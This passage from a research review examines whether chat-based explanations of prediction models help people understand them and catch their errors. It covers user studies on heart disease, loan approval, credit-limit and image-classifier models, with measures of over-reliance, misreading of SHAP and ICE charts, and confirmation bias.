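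A chat that answers one question about one patient at a time could encourage the opposite mistake, generalising from single cases. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training SHAP explanations for 16 loan applications. Forty took part with a researcher present and 107 online. Participants used the individual explanations to form a view of how the model worked in general, but they rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Inputs can interact, so a factor that matters a lot for one applicant may hardly matter for the next. The heart disease participants took no comparable test of how the whole model behaved, so the chat's two-point lead in self-reported understanding should be read with caution.

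The global view is worth keeping, because a doctor may need it to judge whether the model makes medical sense. In the study by Sivaprasad and colleagues, most of the 50 laypeople preferred the global explanation, which ended with a sentence stating which rule applied to the patient. A dashboard could include a similar sentence above its charts.

### Mistaking the chatbot for the heart disease model

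One participant answered a question about the model in the chat questionnaire with "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the dialogue model, which makes no heart disease predictions. The participant may have misunderstood which model the question meant, but the interface makes this an easy mistake. Users select a language model by name, and it appears to answer every question because they can't see the decision tree running on the server.

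The confusion matters because the two models should be doubted for different reasons. Someone who believes Gemini made the prediction might assume it drew on wide medical knowledge, when a small decision tree trained on 237 patients produced it from 13 measurements. They would then take fluent replies as evidence of a good diagnosis. A doctor with the same belief who has seen chatbots invent facts might instead dismiss a SHAP score as another invention, although the server computed it and the chatbot had no part in it.

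The response contract keeps the two models strictly separate in the software, but users see only one assistant. Barbu and colleagues recommend that the interface make clear which component does what. A label beside every result, such as "Prediction by decision tree, tested on 60 patients, 80% correct", would largely achieve this and would also show the error rate to users who don't think to ask for it. The dashboard had only one model, so this confusion could not arise there.

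### A chat inside the dashboard

Three of the five participants gave interviews of about 20 minutes, and all three wanted the interfaces combined. A physiotherapy graduate suggested a chat panel inside the dashboard, and a public health student wanted dashboard elements inside the chat. The third, a radiotherapy student, had no firm view on the arrangement but thought a dashboard suited a professional setting better because it demonstrated the user's expertise. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests a reason for choosing an interface that is unrelated to how well it explains a model.

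The physiotherapy graduate complained that the chat tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor. The contract probably contributes to this. The function returns scores for all the inputs and the template displays them, but the dialogue model never receives the list, so it can't pick out the top factor. A separate function for the top factor would solve this and keep the contract, though the designers would have to anticipate each question of this kind. The same graduate and the public health student also wanted a visible history of their questions, like those in ChatGPT and Claude.

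An interviewee can easily ask for both interfaces, but nobody in this study tried the combination. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it. They trained a bike rental model on too little data so that it would make implausible errors, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. All 42 participants, who had work experience in fields such as marketing and operations, used a dashboard of charts showing how each input affected the prediction. One group could also question a chat assistant, and the other could read a fixed set of written questions and answers.

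After practising with feedback, participants made their own predictions for new cases without the chat or the written answers. Their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model's, so they had learned to correct some of its mistakes. When asked where the model went wrong, they chose the right answer out of six about a third of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between the chat and the written answers on any of these measures. The results are preliminary, and participants made only modest use of the help, so a chat might still benefit people who ask more questions.

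## A loan approval experiment that found over-reliance

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants had to decide whether to accept or reject an AI's prediction. The heart disease study, which compared a chat with a dashboard, did not require this decision. The 306 participants in the loan experiment judged ten applicants twice, once alone and once after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers could therefore count how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice, and test whether this depended on how the system explained its advice.

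### Ten applicants and three wrong recommendations

He and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and did not require lending experience. More than three quarters had no background in machine learning. Each applicant's profile listed eleven facts, including income, loan amount and credit history, in a table and again in words. Participants chose "Credit Worthy" or "Not Credit Worthy", rated their confidence and named the three facts that influenced them most. They then saw the AI's recommendation and answered the same questions again.

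The recommendations came from a model built with XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees. The researchers picked ten applicants so that the model was right about seven. It rejected two creditworthy people and approved one who was not creditworthy, and it was highly confident in two of these mistakes. In a pilot study, 20 other people judged the applicants without advice and got about 60% right, so the model was better than a typical participant but wrong often enough to need checking.

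All five groups saw the recommendation. One group got no explanation of it. The other four could consult the same five explanations:

- a SHAP chart for this applicant
- a counterfactual explanation
- a what-if tool
- a chart of how a single input affects predictions in general
- a path through a decision tree (presumably a simpler stand-in, since the model itself combined many trees)

The dashboard group opened these explanations from tabs. A second group used a rule-based chat, where they clicked on ready-made questions and got a chart or a short text in reply. A third used a version of this chat that kept returning to the facts they had named as most important. The last group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The agent chose an explanation method, ran it and put the result into its own words.

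### Measuring who should have changed their mind

He and colleagues took their two main measures from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Relative positive AI reliance is the rate at which people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative positive self-reliance is the rate at which people kept the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

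Here is an invented record for one participant who judged six of the ten applicants correctly before seeing any advice.

| Cases | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Where the cases count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Neither measure |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | AI reliance, as successes |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | AI reliance, as a failure |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Right | Self-reliance, as a success |
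| 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Self-reliance, as a failure |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither measure |

Her first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right in three cases. She took the advice in two of them, so her relative positive AI reliance is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. In two other cases, her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. She kept her answer once, which makes her relative positive self-reliance 1 ÷ 2, or 0.50. She finished with seven right answers out of ten.

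Somebody who accepted every recommendation would also end with seven, but would score 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance. The two people would have the same accuracy, so the experiment needed an unaided first answer to tell them apart.

Half of her cases count towards neither measure, because in those she and the AI agreed from the start. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* leaves them out because nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed was relying on the AI or on her own judgement. It also argues that being persuaded into a mistake is ethically different from making it unaided. Other researchers count every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experiments, found ten that used this broader count and ten that used the narrower one. A bank might prefer the broader count because it includes the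 last case in the table, where a second look failed to stop a bad loan decision.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

| Group | People | Final accuracy | Agreement with the AI | AI reliance | Self-reliance | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 61 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Rule-based chat | 62 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
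| Chat returning to the user's criteria | 61 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 61 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

Self-reliance was much lower in all four groups that had explanations than in the group without them, and each of these differences was statistically significant. People without explanations scored 0.57, compared with 0.29 for those with the dashboard and 0.11 for those with the agent. The difference between the dashboard and the agent was also significant.

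The paper's abstract says that conversations powered by a language model "amplified over-reliance". The tests support this claim in comparison with the dashboard, but they showed no significant difference between the agent and either rule-based chat. The experiment therefore can't establish that GPT-4 caused more over-reliance than a chat with buttons.

The rule-based chat also helped people who were wrong at first. They accepted correct advice more often with it (0.60) than without explanations (0.35). This was the only significant gain in AI reliance, and the evidence for it is weaker because it meets the usual 5% threshold but not the stricter 1.25% that the researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses.

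The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Final accuracy ranged from 62% to 67%, with no significant difference between groups. Every group did worse on average than the AI's 70%, so participants would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Over-reliance did not lower the number of right decisions in this experiment, but it defeated the purpose of having a person check the AI, because an officer who agrees with the model when it is wrong adds nothing to its decision.

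The agent group spent nearly three times as long as the group without explanations, but the extra time is not a good measure of careful thought. Participants using a chat had to see at least two different explanations for each applicant before moving on. The agent also made an average of 13 language model calls per applicant, so part of the 62 minutes was probably spent waiting.

Its users sent 1,946 messages, about three per applicant. Around 40% were questions that the interface suggested. Some of the others, such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?", asked for an opinion instead of a reason. If the agent bases its answer on the explained model's prediction, the user gets the same recommendation twice and may mistake the second for independent confirmation.

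### Steering people back to their own criteria

The chat that returned to the user's criteria was meant to prevent over-reliance. It drew on "evaluative AI", a proposal that decision support should offer evidence for and against a decision instead of defending a single recommendation. It also resembled cognitive forcing, designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that cognitive forcing could reduce over-reliance.

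Suppose a participant names income, loan amount and credit history as her main reasons. The chat offers her a button to see how income affects the model's predictions in general. If she asks for the SHAP chart, the chat adds a message about how her three criteria figure in it and suggests exploring one of them further. This is meant to help her notice where her reasoning differs from the model's and reconsider both.

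The steering did not work. Self-reliance was 0.26 with the steered chat and 0.23 with the ordinary one, while AI reliance was 0.52 with the steered chat and 0.60 with the ordinary one. The researchers found no significant difference in trust or appropriate reliance. They suggest that the steering may have made some people too reluctant to follow the AI. The lower AI reliance fits this, but it could easily be chance.

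One likely reason for the failure is that the messages told people that they differed from the model but not who was right. A loan officer may know from experience whether a model is right to give income little weight, but a layperson has little basis for judging and may defer to the model. The evidence also came entirely from the model under review. A message citing a fact in the application that counted against the recommendation would have been closer to the original proposal.

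All five groups also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. That requirement is already a way to make people think first, so the extra steering may have had little further effect.

### What the tests say about understanding and trust

According to the abstract, people understood the AI better and trusted it more with the chat than with the dashboard. The paper's main tests do not support this. They found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two rule-based chats, and the researchers conclude that their hypothesis about understanding failed.

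The researchers claim partial support for their hypothesis about trust. Participants with the dashboard or a rule-based chat found the system more understandable and predictable than those without explanations did. The chats scored slightly higher than the dashboard, but not significantly so. No interface made a significant difference to general trust or to the system's perceived competence.

Participants who used the language model agent did worse on the only measure of understanding that showed a clear difference. He and colleagues compared the three facts that each participant named as most important with the loan model's SHAP ranking. The agent group matched the ranking significantly worse than each of the other groups with explanations, even though they requested the SHAP chart more often than people in the rule-based chats did. They opened the chart of how one input affects predictions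 in general far less often, 3.6 times per person against about 14. The rule-based chats showed their options in a fixed order, which may have pushed people towards that chart.

The matching score is an odd measure of understanding, though, because participants named the facts that had influenced their own decisions. Someone who knew that the model relied on credit history but thought income more important would score badly. Asking participants what the model relied on would have distinguished understanding the model from agreeing with it.

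The agent group also tended to trust the system less than the other groups with explanations, although the difference was not significant. Yet it gave up right answers more often than any other group. Participants who trusted the system more did tend to have lower self-reliance, but the correlations were weak (about −0.2). A moderate trust score is therefore poor evidence that somebody would reject wrong advice, but Krjutškov and colleagues interpreted moderate trust scores from their three energy specialists as a sign of appropriate caution.

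### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they know how an everyday object such as a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. With AI, according to Kruschel and colleagues, being given an explanation leads users to overestimate how well they understand the model. To explain the over-reliance in the loan approval experiment, He and colleagues suggest that users had this illusion and that GPT-4's fluent replies made it stronger.

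The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would measure how well each person thinks she understands the model and how well she actually does, then show that the gap is larger where over-reliance is worse. Chromik and colleagues came closer with their loan study, in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test. He and colleagues collected such ratings only once, after the tenth applicant, and did not report a gap between them and tested knowledge.

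Their supporting evidence is a set of correlations. Self-reliance was lower among people who felt they understood the important features better (a correlation of −0.29) and among those who found the explanations more useful (−0.30). Both correlations are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between people. The cause is also uncertain. Someone who has just followed the advice ten times may rate its explanations as useful to be consistent. A generally trusting person may both follow advice and give high ratings, and the researchers did find that people with a greater tendency to trust had lower self-reliance.

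The study's objective measure of understanding, how closely participants matched the model's SHAP ranking, had the same correlation with self-reliance (−0.30) as their self-rated understanding did. This is harder to explain by an illusion of understanding, because we would then expect over-reliance to correlate much more strongly with felt understanding than with objective understanding. A simpler explanation may be that people who adopted the model's reasons also adopted its conclusions, including the wrong ones.

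*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) directly measured a related kind of overconfidence. It had 249 people solve logic problems with AI advice and estimate how many they had got right, then compared the estimates with their actual scores. People who overestimated themselves followed the AI less. When they initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged themselves accurately. So overconfidence doesn't always lead to over-reliance. It matters whether people overestimate their own ability or their understanding of the AI, and the loan experiment didn't measure either by comparing estimates with actual results.

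The over-reliance can also be explained without an illusion. All five methods explained why the model had made its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. A SHAP chart for a wrongly rejected applicant looks as orderly as one for a rightly rejected applicant. A participant who knows little about lending sees reasons for the recommendation and has only her own first impression to weigh against them.

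Tiredness may also have contributed. The researchers paid participants £4 for what they expected to be half an hour's work, plus five pence for each correct decision, but the agent group took twice that long. The group's confidence in its final decisions rose over the first applicants and then fell. He and colleagues interpret this as people becoming overconfident and then correcting themselves, but it could equally be people losing patience. However, the agent group also reported the highest engagement of the five groups, though the difference was not significant.

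### How much weight the result can bear

Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, and the self-reliance score includes only those where the participant's first answer was right. In the invented record above, one different decision would move the score from 0.50 to 0 or 1. Averaging over 61 people reduces this noise, but it does not make three loan applications representative of the mistakes a bank's model might make.

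A participant who was wrong at first about all three has no self-reliance score, because the denominator is zero. The group average depends on whether the calculation excludes these participants or scores them as zero, which would look like complete over-reliance.

The paper's switching rates for the group without explanations appear inconsistent. There were only two possible answers, so each initial disagreement with the advice counts towards exactly one of the two measures. These measures imply that people switched to right advice 35% of the time and to wrong advice 43% of the time. The overall rate should normally lie between these figures, but the paper gives 31%. Averaging ratios person by person or counting missing scores as zeros can produce such a mismatch. *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the data and code, so other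 researchers can settle the question.

The results for the agent group warrant extra caution. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses for the other four groups before collecting data, which prevents them from choosing a favourable comparison afterwards. They added the agent group later as a follow-up, so its participants were not randomly assigned with the others, and part of the difference could come from who happened to sign up at the time. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model might describe the explanations more accurately, or be more persuasive about a wrong one.

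The most important limit for professional use is that the participants were laypeople. A loan officer has seen hundreds of applications and might recognise a wrongly rejected applicant at once. She is also accountable for her decisions, whereas a participant who accepted wrong advice lost five pence. But an officer with forty files to clear may have less patience for checking than a volunteer with ten. The experiment does not let us estimate the net effect of these differences.

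### Later studies

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, with loan officers or anyone else. The nearest follow-up is the bike rental study by Kruschel and colleagues, who found no difference between a language model chat and fixed written answers. They did not record participants' unaided first answers, so the two reliance measures can't be calculated from their results. They also told participants beforehand that the model was imperfect and showed them its errors during practice. This gave participants good reason to doubt the model, which may be why they improved on its predictions.

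Two other experiments suggest that explanations do not always cause such a large fall in self-reliance. In *Knowing About Knowing*, explanations that highlighted important passages made no detectable difference to reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice with and without written explanations. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Neither experiment offered explanations as elaborate as the loan study's five methods, and neither tested a conversation about the explanations.

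Most studies that did use a chat measured something other than reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chat with a dashboard for industrial tasks and asked people how far they intended to rely on each. Chat users were no more willing than dashboard users to depend on their tool alone, but they were more willing to depend on it when they could check its output against another analytical source. That attitude is sensible, but the study did not observe whether people acted on it.

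*Show Me How* (2025) added a chat to counterfactual explanations for people without expertise. Novices seemed inclined to accept its answers, while users who knew about the weaknesses of language models were more cautious. The study did not measure over-reliance directly. It recommends warning users about hallucinations, but this would address only part of the problem found in the loan experiment, where a reply could describe the model's reasons correctly and still support a wrong decision.

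Evidence from professionals is also scarce outside research on conversational explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* includes 22 experiments, all of which measured appropriate reliance through people's actual decisions, and 20 of them used novices.

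## Whether questioning corrects misreadings and exposes wrong decisions

A person who accepts a wrong recommendation after asking about it may have misread the explanation, or may have read it correctly and missed the fault in the decision. In an invented example, a bank's model scores a customer's request for a higher credit card limit at 34 out of 100, and the bank approves requests that score 50 or more. The model's average score is 52. Feature attribution shows that the time since the customer's last missed payment lowered her score by 16 points, her heavy card use lowered it by 9, and the age of her oldest account raised it by 7.

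A reviewer who concludes from the chart that an even older account would have scored higher has misread it, because the attribution covers only the account's present age. That reviewer needs to know more about the explanation method. Another may read every bar correctly but need to know more about the customer, such as that they have never missed a payment. A conversation could meet one of these needs without meeting the other, and most experiments have tested only one.

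### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

*Explanation Navigator* examines misreadings through interviews with nine laypeople about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit card limit from six inputs. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) chart. An ICE chart shows how the score changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed.

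For each explanation, the researchers asked participants which three inputs mattered most, whether a certain input had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that input increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation can answer all four questions. Participants generally read the explanations correctly, but they rarely noticed when one lacked the answer. Instead, they made an assumption about how the chart worked and carried on.

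Four of the nine participants used the SHAP chart to decide whether to raise or lower an input. One reasoned that because three inputs had contributed negatively, their values must be low and should be raised. This would be bad advice if one of them were the number of recent credit applications, where a high number probably lowers the score. Seven participants thought that the inputs changed in the counterfactual were the most important, although the software selects them because a small change to them is enough to change the decision.

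All nine participants ranked the inputs by the shape of their ICE curves. One thought punctual payment had mattered most because its curve was steepest. But a curve can be steep at values far from the applicant's own, and the chart does not measure how much the applicant's own value contributed. Participants also read the effects of several changes from separate curves and added them up. The researchers did not count this as a misreading, but the sum is reliable only if the inputs do not interact, and in a neural network they often do.

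Putting all three explanations on a dashboard did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to stay with the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm it. One participant had used the ICE chart to rank the inputs. When the SHAP chart seemed to agree, the participant took this as proof that an ICE chart can rank inputs.

An ordinary conversational explainer, which worked much like TalkToModel, did little better. Participants got the information they wanted but no explanation of why their earlier conclusions were unfounded. After reading about feature attribution, one participant still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another insisted on using the ICE chart for rankings because it also showed what would happen after a change.

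This evidence is thin because it comes from nine people who first used the chat at the end of a long interview, after they had already applied their own reading of the charts twice. It does give a plausible reason why a correct answer may leave a mistake uncorrected. The user asked a new question and got a good reply, but the earlier mistaken belief never came up.

### Telling users what the current explanation cannot show

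The revised chat treats a question as evidence of what the user thinks the current explanation can show. If she asks which input is most important while looking at an ICE chart, the dialogue model identifies the kind of information she wants. It compares this with stored notes on what ICE charts are for, how the software makes them and what they cannot show. It finds a mismatch and explains that the chart varies one input at a time and does not measure how much each input contributes to the present score. The software then computes a SHAP chart, and the chat explains why this chart answers her question. The ICE chart stays on the screen so she can compare the two.

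This approach comes from studies of how people give up misconceptions. In those studies, readers corrected a false belief more often when a text named it, explained why it was false and supplied an alternative than when the text only gave the correct information.

The online test of the design had 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI or how banks set credit limits. Each participant worked with either SHAP charts or ICE charts. One group got the chart and a short note about it. A second group used a chat that only pointed out what the chart could not show, and a third used the full chat. Chat users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chat, so the test measured what they had learned. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table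 gives the share of these six that participants got right.

| Chart | No chat | Chat that states limits | Chat that states limits and adds a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences between groups were statistically significant. A sceptic might suspect that the chats merely taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. If so, they should have done worse on the four questions that the chart could answer, but they did better. With SHAP, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% without a chat to 80.4% with the full version. (The paper's overall scores for SHAP are four to five points higher than these parts imply for two of the three groups, so the separate figures are the safer ones to use.)

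Other features of the experiment favoured the chats. People who used a chat spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without one. The stored notes listed the misreadings that had come up in the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of information. The chats might not correct a misreading that the designers had not foreseen. Even with the full version, people failed to recognise more than a third of the questions that could not be answered from their chart.

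The experiment also had no group that used an ordinary conversational explainer, because the researchers thought the interviews had settled that point. It therefore shows that the revised chat is better than a chart with a note, but not how much better it is than the chats people already use. The difference could matter a great deal in practice, because 77.5% of the questions participants typed could not be answered from their chart.

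Asking participants for their opinions would not have revealed the improvement. The three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanation to understand. Among participants who saw a SHAP chart, those whose chat only stated limits rated the chart as less detailed than those without a chat did, although they understood its limits better. A bank that chose between these designs by asking users whether the chart had enough detail might reject the one that improved their understanding of its limits.

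### Learning to use a fixed explanation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, report more encouraging results for a chat that does not check for misreadings. Their system, EMCEE, answers questions about a fixed explanation of an image classifier, such as what the colours in a SHAP picture mean. It is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. The researchers had the model generate practice conversations, removed replies that a separate program flagged as false, trained the model on the rest and repeated the process.

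Sixty people with no background in explainable AI, mostly students and staff from fields such as psychology, business and biology, had to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers without seeing any accuracy figures. All three gave the same answers for the five images shown, so participants could only compare the explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that had influenced the classifier. A good classifier might rely on several distinctive features of an animal, while a poor one relied on the background. A third of the participants then talked to EMCEE, a third talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and a third reread the explanation and its description for 15 minutes. Afterward, everyone repeated the test.

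Averaged over the four explanation methods in the study, accuracy rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with the original model, and only from 45% to 47% with rereading. Self-rated understanding on a seven-point scale rose from 3.9 to 5.2 with EMCEE and from 3.9 to 4.7 with the original model, and stayed at about 4.1 with rereading. People who talked to EMCEE thus improved in both self-rated understanding and accuracy, which the studies of diabetes and heart disease models did not establish.

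Only five people in each group saw any one explanation method, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single methods. The comparison group also had nothing new to read. Of the 358 questions participants asked in the two chats, 87 were about basic terms such as "deep learning model", and many others were about how an explanation method works. A good written guide could answer many of these in advance. Kruschel and colleagues gave their comparison group such a guide and found no advantage for the chat.

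EMCEE also made mistakes. Three annotators judged 80% to 87% of its replies in a small sample to be factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for the original model. Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether false replies caused new misunderstandings.

They tested understanding on favourable images, for which the more accurate classifiers had the more sensible explanations, because they wanted to know whether people could use this information when it was there. They acknowledge that explanations do not always reflect how a classifier works. Outside the experiment, a poor classifier may have a more sensible explanation than an accurate one, and a user who has learned to prefer sensible explanations would then choose the wrong classifier. The participants also did not have to find any misclassified images.

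### Finding the faulty step in a language model's reasoning

People can find errors more easily when the explanation contains the work itself. When a language model solves a maths problem, it usually writes out its steps, and a reader can check each one against the problem. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the format of these steps affects how well people find errors. Users could move through the steps with buttons, but none of the formats let them ask questions.

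One problem in the paper asks for the floor area, in square feet, of a bathroom with ten six-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length. The sides are 5 and 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. A faulty solution might not convert inches to feet. The researchers used solutions with nine kinds of planted errors in the experiment, including wrong calculations, missing steps and confused units.

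The 125 participants were undergraduates at two American universities. Each student saw ten solutions in one format and had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The ordinary format was plain text. The three interactive formats showed the steps as highlighted text, as lines of simplified computer code or as a graph with arrows between the quantities. They also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution.

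| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Participants did significantly better with all three interactive formats than with plain text, both on verdicts and on finding the faulty step. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper gives the same overall test result for all three outcomes, probably a copying error, but the separate comparisons between formats differ across outcomes.

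Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so someone who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Accuracy at finding the faulty step is therefore more informative, and it was 19 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text. The experiment can't show which feature caused the difference, because the interactive formats added the summary, colours, buttons and a new layout all at once.

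A SHAP chart for a credit score contains no step that a reviewer could recalculate and find false, so she has to compare the model's reasons with something outside the explanation, such as the customer's records or her own experience.

This difference may help explain why studies of written explanations disagree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI help with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. With a language model's explanation, participants recovered from fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers (47.5%), but this was more than the 27.5% they recovered from when they saw only the AI's prediction. They also agreed more often with its right answers, and their accuracy of 72.5% exceeded the AI's 60%. LSAT questions test reasoning, so a reader may be able to spot a bad argument by comparing it with the question.

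Other experiments found no such benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations made people follow predictions more often overall, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the explanations people rated most helpful were produced independently of how the AI had reached its answer. As explanations became more convincing, people got worse at detecting wrong answers.

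### Judging answers from an AI that is usually right

A reviewer normally knows that the system she is checking has a good record, so she has reason to believe it before she looks at the case. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a language model, knowing that the model was right most of the time. Both studies used difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, so that participants could seldom rely on their own knowledge.

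In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. They then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and answered again. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. They moved towards it less when it was wrong, so the conversations gave them some ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

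Half of the participants read an argument for each of the two answers before the chat began. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they were right more often when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. These participants also gave less well-calibrated probabilities, perhaps because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right.

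In the second study, which had no chat, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated which answer was right, read a long answer from GPT-4, and estimated again. GPT-4 was correct 75% of the time. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. On average, this research left them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group who were paid $15 for every correct answer.

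Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A long answer can contain several true claims before a wrong conclusion, and someone who looks up a few of the true claims may then trust the conclusion as well. The study's results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because hard questions can also lead an unbiased researcher to misleading sources.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as this group got 73% of the answers right and the other group got 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Chats that suggest questions to their users may likewise leave out the question that would expose the model's mistake.

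Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right on average. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others did worse than almost everyone. Seeing an AI answer with a 75% chance of being right gave the main study's participants no clear advantage, though ten people are too few for firm conclusions.

These results suggest that what people see before they start checking affects what they find. People who read one answer first grew more confident in it, while those who first read a case for each side were better at detecting errors. Neither study isolated the effect of order. All participants in both studies gave an estimate before seeing any AI answer or argument, and the studies differed in their participants, language models and tasks. A test of order would have half the participants do their research before seeing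 the AI's answer and half afterwards. Making people commit to an answer first is evidently not enough to prevent over-reliance on the AI, since participants in the loan approval experiment did this and still relied on it too much.

### Leading and neutral questions

The conversations in the first study give some evidence of which questions expose errors. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5 had been wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these, the model simply supported the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer by approaching the question from different directions, or did both. The other 12 included slips and lucky guesses.

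The researchers had advised all participants to ask the model for specific facts before asking for an overall answer, and to request detailed reasoning. They also suggested presenting each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question and restarting the conversation in between, so that the model's first reply could not influence its second. Because everyone got this advice, the study can't show how much it helped. Looking for contradictions works only if the model is inconsistent, so it would not expose a newer model that makes the same error every time.

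Asking more questions does not necessarily help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly, perhaps because they talked longer about the questions they found hardest. The pattern did not recur in the new study.

The wording of a question can influence the answer. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) pairs neutral questions with ones that assume something false, such as "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" It defines confirmation bias in a language model as a systematic tendency to amplify the assumptions in a prompt, even when they are misleading or false. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured a related effect in language models that search for evidence before they answer. Planting a wrong hypothesis before the search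 lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, although the effect varied widely between models. The drop could also be caused by a tendency to trust or please the user. According to *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), how far people strengthen their own biases in this way is still largely unexplored.

A leading question can hide a fault even if the answer is accurate. For example, the request for a higher limit from the customer at the start of this section scored 34. The reviewer has seen in the file that the customer uses 85% of her present limit, and suspects that this is the problem. She asks the dialogue model, "Did her heavy card use bring the score down?" The model requests the attribution for card use and correctly replies that it lowered the score by 9 points. The answer fits what she already thought, and she confirms the refusal.

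Suppose she had asked, "Which inputs changed her score most, and what values did the model use?" The reply would list the time since the last missed payment first, with a value of 0 months that lowered the score by 16 points. She would check the file, where a missed payment this month would appear, and find that the customer has never missed one. The bank's software had stored the empty field as a zero. If she then entered the correct code for "no missed payments" as a what-if analysis, the model would return 55, and the request would qualify for approval.

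The chat did not detect the fault in either version. The neutral question only led it to show the wrong value to a reviewer who could check it. The revised chat in *Explanation Navigator* would not have intervened after the leading question, because feature attribution can answer that question. A fixed display of the three largest contributions with their values would have worked as well as the neutral question, and the reviewer would not have had to ask for it. If the values had been correct but the model had weighed them badly, the list might not have helped her.

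### A direct test of error detection

In May 2026, Kruschel and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had directly examined whether a language model's help with explanations makes people better at spotting a prediction model's errors and improves their performance when that prediction model is imperfect. The loan approval experiment came close because it recorded whether people rejected wrong recommendations, but it did not test whether they knew where the model tended to make mistakes.

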